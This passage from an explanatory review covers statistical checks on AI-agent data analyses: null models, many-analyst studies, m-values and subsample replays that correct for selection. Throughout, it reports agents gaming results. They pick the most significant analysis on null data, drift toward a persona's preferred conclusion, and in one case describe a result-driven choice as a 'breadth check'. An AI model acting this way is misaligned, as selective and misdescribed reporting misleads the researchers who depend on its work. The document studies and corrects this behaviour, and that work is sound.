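People also have to decide what to do when a second method gives an absurd answer. When the researchers compared Kosmos's estimates for these datasets with the published ones, they left out those in which the software had put the centre of a distribution far below every observed value. This removed two datasets from the synapse comparison and two from the connection comparison. The exclusions are easy to defend, but the researchers made them after they knew the results, so the correlations of 0.77 and 0.46 for the remaining estimates overstate the agreement.

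### Comparing a finding with random genes

A null model is an artificial comparison in which the claimed effect is absent, such as shuffled labels or randomly chosen genes. It shows how often an equally strong result would appear by chance. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used null models to check three hypotheses about radiation biology produced by Kosmos. They rebuilt each analysis from public data, then repeated it with random genes in place of the ones Kosmos had named.

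The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation respond more strongly afterwards through p53, a protein that helps control the response to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly irradiation represses one group of genes and induces another in breast cancer cells. The third was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

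| Claim | Data | Result | Random sets at least as extreme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts repression | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts induction | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| 12 genes predict recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |
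| (same 12 genes) | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | |

"Refuted" is too strong for the first claim. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.40, so this dataset provides little evidence against the hypothesis. It also could not have provided statistically significant support, because even a perfect correlation would have had a two-sided p-value of 0.083.

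The case for CDO1 is weaker than it looks. If the dataset covered 20,000 genes, 78 of them (0.39%) would do at least as well as CDO1. That rank would be impressive if Kosmos had picked CDO1 for biological reasons before looking at the correlations, but not if it had searched all the genes for a strong correlation. A fair null model would include the search, by repeatedly shuffling the radiation responses among the cell lines and recording the strongest correlation found for any gene each time.

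The two results for the 12 genes seem to conflict. The genes beat about 98% of random sets on concordance, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first (0.5 is no better than guessing). They were unremarkable on the hazard ratio, the factor by which risk rises for each one-unit increase in the score. But the hazard ratio depends on the score's scale, so a score that varies little between patients can have a large ratio and still separate them poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention putting the scores on a common scale, so concordance is probably the better guide.

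The hazard ratio still shows why null models are useful. Its ordinary p-value was 0.007, strong evidence that the score is related to recurrence, but more than a third of random 12-gene scores had effects at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that many gene sets partly reflect how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, which predicts recurrence even if the genes in the set have no special role.

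Reruns would not reveal this, because each would average the same 12 genes in the same patients and get 2.46 again. That number is correct, but the null model can refute the interpretation that these particular genes are special, because it provides a comparison that reruns lack.

Random sets can also be an unfair comparison. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their method treats genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. Averaging ten related proteins gives a clearer pattern than averaging ten unrelated ones, so the Kosmos matrix score would have an advantage over scores from randomly drawn proteins.

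A better null model for the breakpoint would use scores built the same way Kosmos built its own. For each of several hundred other pathways, an analyst could pick a central protein, average the ten members most strongly correlated with it, and fit the two-segment line. If few of these scores bent as sharply as the matrix score, the bend would be unusual. If many of them bent near 0.57, the cause might be the spacing of pseudotime or a change affecting much of the neuron at once, and the breakpoint would no longer be evidence of something specific to the matrix.

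## The spread of results over defensible analyses

A re-analysis compares a finding with one alternative, but path luck depends on how often all the other reasonable choices would have led to the same conclusion. Researchers first measured this by giving one dataset to many teams of people. An agent can do an analysis for a dollar or two, so it is now practical to compare one reported result with thousands of others that someone could have reported.

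### Human teams with the same data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread. Peers' ratings of the analyses didn't explain it either, so dropping the lower-rated analyses would probably not have removed it.

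In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same international survey data to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. According to Balaji and colleagues, the features the study identified explained 2.6% of the variation and left 95.2% unexplained.

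In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, from pensions to housing. One team might relate the share of immigrants to support for public health care, and another might relate recent migration to support for public housing. They could get different answers and both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had set out to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the study, but some of the spread in any such project comes from teams answering different questions. Organizers can reduce that part by fixing the quantity that every team must estimate.

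A broader study suggests that these two cases are not typical. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyze the data for each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a tolerance. But most reanalyses still supported the original claim, according to the Max Planck Society's *Same Data, Different Results*, and observational studies were less robust than experiments. The red-card and immigration data are both observational.

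### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

One analyst working alone can also produce a spread like this. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, the analyst lists the decisions that a question leaves open, lists the defensible options for each, and runs every combination. For the hospital file, the decisions might be whether to keep the two patients with extreme ferritin readings (2 options), which other variables to adjust for (4), and how to handle data from patients who went home before recovering (3), for a total of 24 analyses.

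A specification curve plots the 24 estimates from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval. A grid underneath marks the options used to produce each estimate, so a reader might see, for instance, that all the largest estimates come from analyses that leave out the two extreme patients.

Because the 24 results come from the same 60 patients, they aren't 24 separate pieces of evidence. To judge them together, the analyst can shuffle the ferritin values among the patients, which breaks any real link with recovery, and rerun all 24 analyses on the shuffled data. The analyst then repeats this many times. Suppose 11 of the 24 analyses are significant on the real data. If 8% of the shuffled datasets produce 11 or more significant results, the p-value for the whole set is 0.08.

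The method's weakness is that it depends on an analyst's list of choices. It counts every combination of them equally, even one that hardly any analyst would choose, and it leaves out whatever the analyst didn't think of. Agents might help with the omissions, because a large group of them will try analyses that one person would not have listed.

### Nearly 5,000 runs by agents

Bertran and colleagues used agents in place of the human teams. They ran two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on three datasets, for 4,946 runs in all. The datasets were the red-card data, a randomized trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers take, and an American election survey with questions about television news and political ideology. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, which largely answers Engzell's objection.

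The prompts came in five versions. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity.

| Framing | What the prompt told the agent | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No opinion on the hypothesis | 23% |
| Favourable | The hypothesis is true, and a journal submission depends on the result | 22% |
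| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive analysis you can defend | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, in more forceful terms, and keep quiet about it in the report | 57% |

The auditor passed 67% of runs overall. Even among these, the estimates for the election survey ranged from negative to positive.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points between the first and last framings on the election survey, and by 66 points on the programming trial. Almost all of this difference came from the instruction to search. The sceptical and favourable framings, which only gave the agent an expectation, produced similar results. The audit reduced the effect of the confirmation-seeking prompts but did not remove it.

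Bertran and colleagues also ran a test closer to checking a published finding. They gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the details missing from the team's description hardly mattered. The test doesn't show how much the described choices mattered, because every agent started from them. The confirmatory reruns of the Kosmos breakpoint had the same limit.

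### Agents with opposed beliefs

Miao and colleagues chose four questions on which researchers have disagreed. One was whether immigration changes how much people support the welfare state. The others were about the effects of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants much looser ones. They ran 20 agents with each persona, 160 in total. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds of analysis, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

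The reports tended to match the personas. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of welfare support per extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap between human teams with opposed views on immigration was 0.028 in the immigration study.

Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. It was close to zero in the first round and grew over the ten rounds as the agents moved towards different kinds of model. It grew again when each agent chose which model to report. In one pair of logs, both agents saw a small negative association between immigration and welfare support, and each responded in a way that a reviewer could defend. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were responsible,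 and planned to compare each country only with itself at other times.

When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that no real relationship remained, there was still a gap of 0.008 between the personas. That part of the original gap cannot reflect anything true about immigration. A gap also remained when every agent had to estimate the same quantity, so the personas weren't just answering different questions. But the choice of question had a large effect. Statistical models that used the existing share of immigrants leaned strongly towards negative results, while those that used recent migration leaned towards positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents were more likely to use recent migration.

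### Whether reviewers can tell

An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Balaji and colleagues mistakenly credit this figure to Bertran and colleagues. People with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, with three judges for each report, and 31 of the 40 (78%) received a pass from at least two of their judges.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other, scoring only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, fewer than the 31 that a reviewer that passed everything would have matched. The pass rates therefore show that most of these analyses look acceptable to a trained reader, but they are poor evidence that the AI reviewer can pick out the unacceptable ones.

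Both kinds of reviewer saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as in a published paper. They did not see the 99 models that the agent had tried and left out. The auditor in the other experiment read whole transcripts and rejected more than half of the runs that had confirmation-seeking prompts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a search for favourable results is easier to notice in a transcript than in a summary of the chosen model.

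### Is a stated belief enough?

Miao and colleagues conclude that a stated belief alone can push an agent towards opposite findings, but Bertran and colleagues found that stated expectations barely mattered. The results may differ because an agent with 100 fitted models has far more room to act on a preference than one that carries out a single analysis of a fixed quantity. Besides stating a belief, the personas in Miao and colleagues' experiment told the agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and trust its own judgment about which findings were most important, and each round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question."

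The choice of AI model also matters. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts, first on the same model and then on two newer ones. In the table, z is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a negative gap means the anti-immigration agents reported more negative results.

| Model | Reports significant in the persona's direction | Gap in average z |
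|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (original experiment) | 62% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (repeated) | 59% | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0% | +0.2 |

The effect was almost unchanged on the old model and disappeared on both new ones. The original paper gives its gap as −5.7 in the text, but Gunsilius and colleagues read −4.2 from its figure. The repetition also revealed that the data file released with the original paper placed some respondents in the wrong country. Gunsilius and colleagues suspect that this fault arose when the file was prepared for release. Sonnet 4.6 produced a similar gap with the faulty file and a corrected one.

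The persona effect occurs in Sonnet 4.6 but not in all analysis agents. The evidence here covers only one question, and newer agents can still search for favourable results, as GPT-6-Luna did when a prompt asked for a compelling finding.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. Let Π be a probability distribution over defensible analysis paths, which says how likely an analyst is to take each one. Let T(A) be the result of path A on the actual data, such as an estimate or a z-statistic, and let t₀ be the reported result. The m-value is

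m = 2 × min{ P(T(A) ≤ t₀), P(T(A) ≥ t₀) }, with A drawn from Π

The m-value is twice the share of analysis paths whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. The doubling puts it on the same scale as a two-sided p-value. Unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical new data analyzed the same way, the m-value is based on different analyses of the same data.

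Suppose a report on the hospital file leaves out the two patients with extreme ferritin readings and gets z = 2.58 (p = 0.01). Of 200 other defensible analyses, eight also leave out these patients, and four of those eight have a z of at least 2.58. None of the 192 analyses that keep the patients reaches 2.58. The upper tail is therefore 4/200 = 0.02, and doubling it gives m = 0.04. The result is statistically significant, but it lies among the most extreme 5% of analyses.

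An m-value has its own margin of error. If the 200 analyses are independent, the standard error is 2 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.02, so the true value could easily be 0.08 or close to zero. The margin is wider in practice because analyses from the same agent run tend to resemble each other. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs.

If someone picked the reported analysis at random from Π, every m-value between 0 and 1 would be equally likely, and only 5% of reports would have one below 0.05. If a much larger share of a collection of reports has m-values below 0.05, the reported analyses were not picked at random from Π.

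### Agentic Bootstrap

The formula is useless without Π, and human analysts rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped. Agentic Bootstrap estimates Π from agents' logs. For the immigration question it worked like this:

1. A language model wrote three personas: for immigration, against it, and neutral.
2. Twenty agents ran with each persona. Each fitted 100 models over ten rounds, with instructions to vary the outcome, the immigration measure, the statistical method, the sample, the period, the construction of variables and the controls.
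3. The software logged every model, including those that no agent chose to report.
4. An AI reviewer judged each model. Of about 6,000, 4,392 remained.
5. The m-value of any reported result is twice the smaller of its two tails among these 4,392.

The 60 runs cost about $100, at $1.68 each. The same runs can then be used to get an m-value for any number of reports on the same question.

The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data can yield a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one, though 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, while the average confidence interval from a single model was 0.014 wide. Some of that spread is sampling noise, because models that use different countries or years also use different people. But if the confidence intervals are about right, noise alone would produce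 a width of about 0.014, so most of the variation comes from the analytic choices.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses.

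They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could be, but people and agents may also analyze data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. In the finance task, human estimates had much longer tails than GPT-5.2's, so many human estimates would get tiny m-values against the AI runs even without selective reporting. The 42 teams also produced 897 analyses, about 21 each, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for a large share of the extreme results.

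One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. The m-value doubles the share of models in one tail, so about 1.5% of the agents' models, or some 65 of them, were at least as negative. Results like these deserve suspicion because the data cover only 46 countries, and a z-statistic of −12 for a country-level measure often comes from treating all the respondents in a country as independent evidence about it. If the reviewer let through models with that mistake, the tails of the comparison distribution are too long, and extreme reports look more ordinary than they should.

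### Reading p and m together

Miao and colleagues sort results into four groups by their p-values and m-values.

| p-value | m-value | Their label | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Robust signal | This analysis finds an effect, and so do most others |
| Small | Small | Analysis-fragile | This analysis finds an effect that most others don't |
| Large | Large | No effect | This analysis finds nothing, and neither do most others |
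| Large | Small | Inconsistent | This analysis finds nothing, but most others find an effect |

The first label, "robust signal", is too strong. On the immigration question, reports with z = −5 and z = +2.8 would both be significant, and both would have m-values above 0.05 because they lie inside the range from −5.3 to 2.9. With a cut-off of 0.05 for both the p-value and the m-value, they would count as robust signals of opposite effects. A large m-value shows that a result is not unusual. Judging whether the conclusion holds up also requires the share of analyses that agree with it in sign and significance, which the specification curve shows directly.

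A result with a small m-value can still be correct. Suppose again that two laboratories measured ferritin in different units, and that 199 of 200 analysts miss this and find a strong association with slow recovery. The last analyst notices, converts the units, and finds no association. That analysis has a large p-value and a tiny m-value, so it lands in the "inconsistent" group even though it is the only correct one. Something similar could happen whenever the usual method is biased and a specialist knows a better one. When an m-value is small, it makes sense to ask which choice makes the result unusual and whether there is a good reason for that choice.

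### Which analyses belong in the comparison?

In the ferritin example, 4% of the 200 analyses left out the two patients, and m came to 0.04. If 60% had left them out, and half of those had again reached a z of 2.58, m would have been 0.6, even though the patients, the reported analysis and its p-value would be the same. The m-value here therefore measures how common the exclusion is among whichever analysts supply the comparison. If the comparison analyses come from an agent that habitually leaves out such patients, a finding that depends on the exclusion will look typical.

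Gunsilius and colleagues raise the same problem with the personas. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona would shift the collection of estimates towards negative values, and could make a negative result look ordinary when it had been unusual before. The equal split between agents for, against and neutral is just as arbitrary, since nobody claims that a third of researchers hold each view. The personas may also do little to widen the search in a model that doesn't follow them.

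In their example, GPT-6-Luna, working for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank, reported a negative effect of immigration with z = −2.63 and p = 0.012. Of 811 analyses collected from 60 sessions with different framings, about 12% had a z-statistic at or below −2.63, which gives m = 0.23, or 0.25 if every session counts equally. The result was unremarkable among the alternatives, even though the agent had partly selected it for its significance. An m-value can miss this kind of selection because other agents that search the same data will find similar results.

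The models in the collection also differ from the ones people report. The collection contains every model that passed the AI review, whether or not an agent would have chosen to report it, and the agents were explicitly told to try some models without control variables. A published analysis is one that somebody was prepared to defend. Even an honest researcher who picked the best-justified model without looking at its result would not be picking at random from the collection.

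Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4. The m-values of the human reports kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), and 93% of the reports stayed on the same side of 0.05. This suggests that the m-values don't depend much on the choice of model. But both collections used the same personas and the same list of things to vary, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of those choices.

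A more careful report would give the m-value under several versions of Π. One version could use only the neutral agents, another could use only the models that agents chose to report, and a third could count each distinct combination of choices once. An m-value that stays near 0.04 under all of them is informative. If it varies between 0.04 and 0.6, the useful finding is which choice causes the change.

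### Finding the choices in the code

All of this requires knowing which choices the agents made. Researchers usually write a list of decisions and classify each analysis against it. Balaji and colleagues' ForkSCOPE instead builds the list from the analyses themselves. A language model reads each script, marks the lines that carry out a decision, and merges different wordings of the same action into one option. It then groups the options into forks. Two options go in the same fork if they are alternative answers to one question, and in different forks if a competent analyst could do both in one script.

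Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the agent analyses of the red-card data, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 human ones. It produced 777 options in 317 forks. Most forks were rare. To find the important ones, they calculated an effective number of options for each fork:

effective options = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of analyses that take option i, and never reaching the fork counts as an option. A 50–50 split gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives 1.22. Seventeen forks scored above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses. The one most closely connected with the agents' verdicts was how to estimate the standard errors, a choice that many readers would skip over in a methods section. This is only an association, because agents that made one choice also tended to make certain others.

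A list of possible decisions written beforehand would have left out many that the agents made. Bertran and colleagues sorted the same agents' decisions using 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. The seven kinds of variation in Agentic Bootstrap are probably incomplete too.

ForkSCOPE's own results vary between runs because it relies on a language model at every stage. Its grouping step found between 281 and 317 forks when repeated on identical input. The common forks were stable, however, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one build appeared again in a second, independent build. The human sample was too small to show whether people and agents favour different options.

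### A multiverse for the breakpoint

The Kosmos breakpoint would suit this kind of study, because its analysis involved several open choices and each model takes seconds to fit. An analyst could try four lists of matrix proteins, two ways of combining them into a score, three ways of ordering the pools (the supplied pseudotime, pseudotime from another starting pool, and measured tau) and three ways of handling proteins that the mass spectrometer did not detect. These choices combine into 72 analyses, and agents could suggest further options.

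The analyses should be compared on the gap between the breakpoint and the point where pools with tangles begin to predominate, because the claim that the matrix fails after tau accumulates depends on that gap. Pseudotime and tau have different units, so each analysis could report the gap as the number of pools between the two points, negative if the breakpoint comes first.

In some of the 72 analyses, a smooth curve or a straight line may fit better than a kink, so there is no breakpoint to report. Leaving these analyses out would bias the comparison. If a smooth curve fit best in 40 of the 72, an m-value from the other 32 could make the location of Kosmos's breakpoint look typical, even though most of the analyses had no breakpoint.

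## Selection within a run

Suppose an agent tests a treatment's effect on 20 independent outcomes, none of which the treatment changes, and always reports the outcome with the smallest p-value. It will report a significant result (p < 0.05) on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of datasets, all of them false. As in the ferritin example, a rerun on one of these datasets repeats the same search, so it will report the same outcome with the same p-value.

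Reruns on the same data cannot reveal the problem, for the following reasons:

1. Given the same file, the agent makes the same choice whether or not the effect is real. Agreement is equally likely in both cases and is no evidence for either.
2. A p-value of 0.01 would be correct for an outcome chosen in advance. But the agent reports this outcome only on datasets where it beats the other 19.
3. The p-value is therefore misleading because of what the agent would have reported on other datasets, and measuring that requires other datasets.

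On new data, the agent would usually report a different outcome. It chooses any given outcome on 5% of all datasets, but on 91% of the datasets where that outcome's p-value is 0.01 or less. So among the datasets where it chooses that outcome, 18% have a p-value that small, and the correct p-value is 0.18. The m-value can't correct for this because it varies the analysis while holding the data fixed.

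### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how often real agents report such findings. They simulated a randomized trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, recorded after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. GPT-6-Luna led with a significant result on 98% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 54%.

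When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's finished programs on new datasets without effects, the programs gave a significant result only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, so the tests themselves were sound. The false findings came from choosing which test to report.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) traces the vast majority of agents' "yes" answers on data without a real pattern to two errors. Some agents tried several models and based their answer on the most significant one. Others misread their own output and treated a high p-value as strong evidence. Correcting for selection helps only with the first error.

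### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues correct a p-value by estimating how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. Let u be the reported p-value, and let U be the p-value that the same analysis would give on a random dataset without the effect. If the test is sound, U is at most u with probability u. But the reader sees this analysis only because the agent chose it, so by Bayes' rule the relevant probability is

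P(U ≤ u | chosen) = u × P(chosen | U ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier, λ. It is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the one reported, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses that analysis. The corrected p-value is u × λ. Anav Sood's *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) provides the underlying framework but requires a known selection procedure. Nobody can write down an agent's procedure, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate λ by observing what the agent chooses.

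They need only two rates. Let a₁ be the share of datasets on which the agent chooses the analysis when U is at most u, and a₀ the share when U is above u. Then

corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the analysis on 80% of the datasets where it gives a result at least that strong and on 40% of the others. The numerator is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 and the denominator is 0.024 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.412, so the corrected p-value is 0.058 and λ is 1.94. If both rates were 40%, λ would be 1 and the p-value would not change. If the agent never chose the analysis when it gave a weaker result, the corrected p-value would be 1.

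An agent can distort results without searching for the smallest p-value. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has two analyses and chooses the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. When there is no true effect, it chooses the first analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time on average when p is 0.05 or less. The ratio of these rates, λ, is 1.95, so a 5% test gives a false positive on 9.75% of the datasets where the agent chooses that analysis.

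### Replaying the agent on subsamples

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the code for the reported analysis.
2. Draw a random subsample of the data, run the saved code on it, and note whether the p-value is at most u or above it.
3. Run a fresh agent on the subsample with the original prompt.
4. Record whether it chooses the same analysis.
5. Repeat until both groups have enough replays, then put the two rates into the formula.

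Each replay is an open rerun, but on different data. The saved code runs quickly, while in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. Sorting the subsamples with that code first, then using the agent only on the ones needed, therefore saves time.

Gunsilius and colleagues draw subsamples without replacement because an agent that notices duplicates may change its analysis. A bootstrap sample of 200 people from 2,000, drawn with replacement, contains at least one duplicate more than 99.99% of the time. In early tests, agents also noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent part of the run trying to reconcile the two, so the team now edits the documentation to match each subsample.

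The subsamples are also small, often a tenth of the data, which weakens the chance pattern that may have led the agent to its original finding. A result 2.58 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01) in the full data averages only about 0.8 standard errors from zero in subsamples of that size.

To check whether two runs chose the same analysis, the software first prompts the replayed agent to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it used, without revising them. The agent then sees the original agent's statement and judges whether the two match. The outcome, population, control variables and exclusions must be the same. The agent ignores differences in wording, code and the method for computing standard errors.

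The correction assumes that the agent does not use the p-value to choose its method for standard errors, so it would miss selection of that kind. This matters because Balaji and colleagues found that, of the agents' choices, this one was the most closely connected with their verdicts on the red-card data.

### Results after correction

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on Luna, using the simulated trial and data from three published economics studies. In the real data, they either shuffled the treatment or invented one, so it could have no effect. Under the corrected test, a finding is significant only if the upper 95% limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

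| Data | Significant before correction | Significant after | Chosen again when p was as small | Chosen again when p was larger | Median λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial (99 datasets) | 98% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 0.31% | 19 |
| Workplace wellness (34) | 100% | 8.8% | 27.0% | 0.99% | 22 |
| Financial information for mothers (34) | 97% | 0% | 23.3% | 0.69% | 20 |
| Ethical shopping (34) | 94% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 0.71% | 10 |

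The correction removed nearly all the false findings. The remaining false-positive rates are close to 5%, but with about 100 datasets in each experiment, the true rates could be roughly 2 to 12%. Part of the reduction came from 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, where no replay chose the original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate and the finding counted as not significant.

The correction also misses some true effects. In another simulation, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. A pre-planned test of that outcome would detect the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test found a significant result on 49% of datasets. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

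### Testing the assumptions

The prompt has to be independent of the data. If a person reads the first results and rewrites the prompt, every replay starts from instructions that already reflect those results. The confirmatory prompt for the Kosmos breakpoint is an extreme case because it contained the finding. Replays would test the same claim on every subsample, so λ would be 1 and the p-value would not change, however much selection had come before.

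The units in the data must be independent. For survey data from many countries, this can mean drawing whole countries. The method doesn't cover time series or maps, where neighbouring observations depend on each other.

The agent has to report its analysis truthfully and judge matches correctly. Small errors matter when an agent rarely repeats an analysis. With the rates from the simulated trial, a p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25. If the agent wrongly declared a match in 1% of the replays that chose a different analysis, the same p-value would become only 0.08.

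The original test must also be valid. In the *Fisher-R1* example where GPT-5.4 ran a linear regression despite outliers, a rank-based test correctly found no significant association. Multiplying the regression's p-value by λ would not make the regression valid.

The most demanding assumption is that λ is about the same in subsamples as in the full data. This can fail when an outcome other than the reported one has a real effect. Suppose an agent always reports the smaller of two p-values. The first outcome has no effect, and the second has a real effect that averages three standard errors from zero in the full data. By chance, the agent reports the first outcome with p = 0.01. In full-size datasets, the first outcome rarely has the smaller p-value, so λ is about 14 and the correct p-value is 0.14. In subsamples a tenth of the size, the real effect averages less than one standard error from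 zero. The first outcome then has the smaller p-value far more often, so λ is about 2.6 and the corrected p-value is 0.026. More replays would not fix this error, because they would only make the estimate of the subsample λ more precise. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge this as a known limitation of subsampling.

In 13 of their simulated datasets, the programme had a real effect on some outcomes, but the agent chose one that was unaffected. The published rates imply that none of those 13 findings remained significant after correction, which is somewhat reassuring, but 13 is a small number.

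They also told agents to follow known selection rules on the immigration data and compared the estimates with exact answers. Under the most selective rule, the replays gave a corrected p-value of 0.366, and the exact value was 0.350. The exact values also came from subsamples, so the comparison confirms that replays measure λ accurately at that size but doesn't test the step from subsamples to the full data.

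### Minimum wages

In 1994 the economists David Card and Alan Krueger published a study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the study's data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. One model, Luna, reported that the increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. The team then replayed Luna's run on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants and did the same with other models.

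| Model | Reported p | Chosen again when p was as small | Chosen again when p was larger | λ | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Luna's corrected p-value is below 0.05, but its upper limit is 0.052, so the corrected test does not count the finding as significant. The choice of employment measure had a large influence. When another measure would have given a more significant result, Luna still used its usual one, which leaves out managers, 39% of the time, so this choice was partly a default. But Luna chose every measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not.

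Sonnet showed no selection here, although it had led with false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. In 97% of replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It named Card and Krueger in 19% of replays. Disguising the data made little difference (λ = 1.01).

Replays measure only the agent's own selection, so they can't detect selection in a published study that the agent remembers. If the agent copies the published analysis every time, λ will be 1 even if the original authors chose that analysis after looking at the same data.

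### Immigration and welfare

The second application is Luna's immigration report for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank, with p = 0.012. Luna had fitted the same regression to six measures of support for welfare and led with support for helping the unemployed, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in the log, Luna had described running the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

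Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Luna's run 1,000 times on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries. Luna chose the same analysis in 15.8% of replays where the p-value was at least as small as the original and in 6.4% of the others. The resulting correction factor, λ, is 2.42, which raises the p-value to 0.030. The upper limit on the corrected p-value is also below 0.05, so the finding remains significant at the 5% level.

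Luna chose this analysis in 13 of 20 reruns on the full data. This 65% agreement rate does not reveal the selection, which is visible only when the data change.

The subsamples here contain about a third of the countries, so they retain more of the original pattern than a tenth would. The paper gives a limit on how far this can distort the rates, but even if Luna would choose this analysis on 65% of fresh datasets, the limit allows an error of 27 percentage points, more than either measured rate. That is a worst case, but it means the result depends more on the simulations than on the mathematical guarantee.

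### Why agents' own corrections fail

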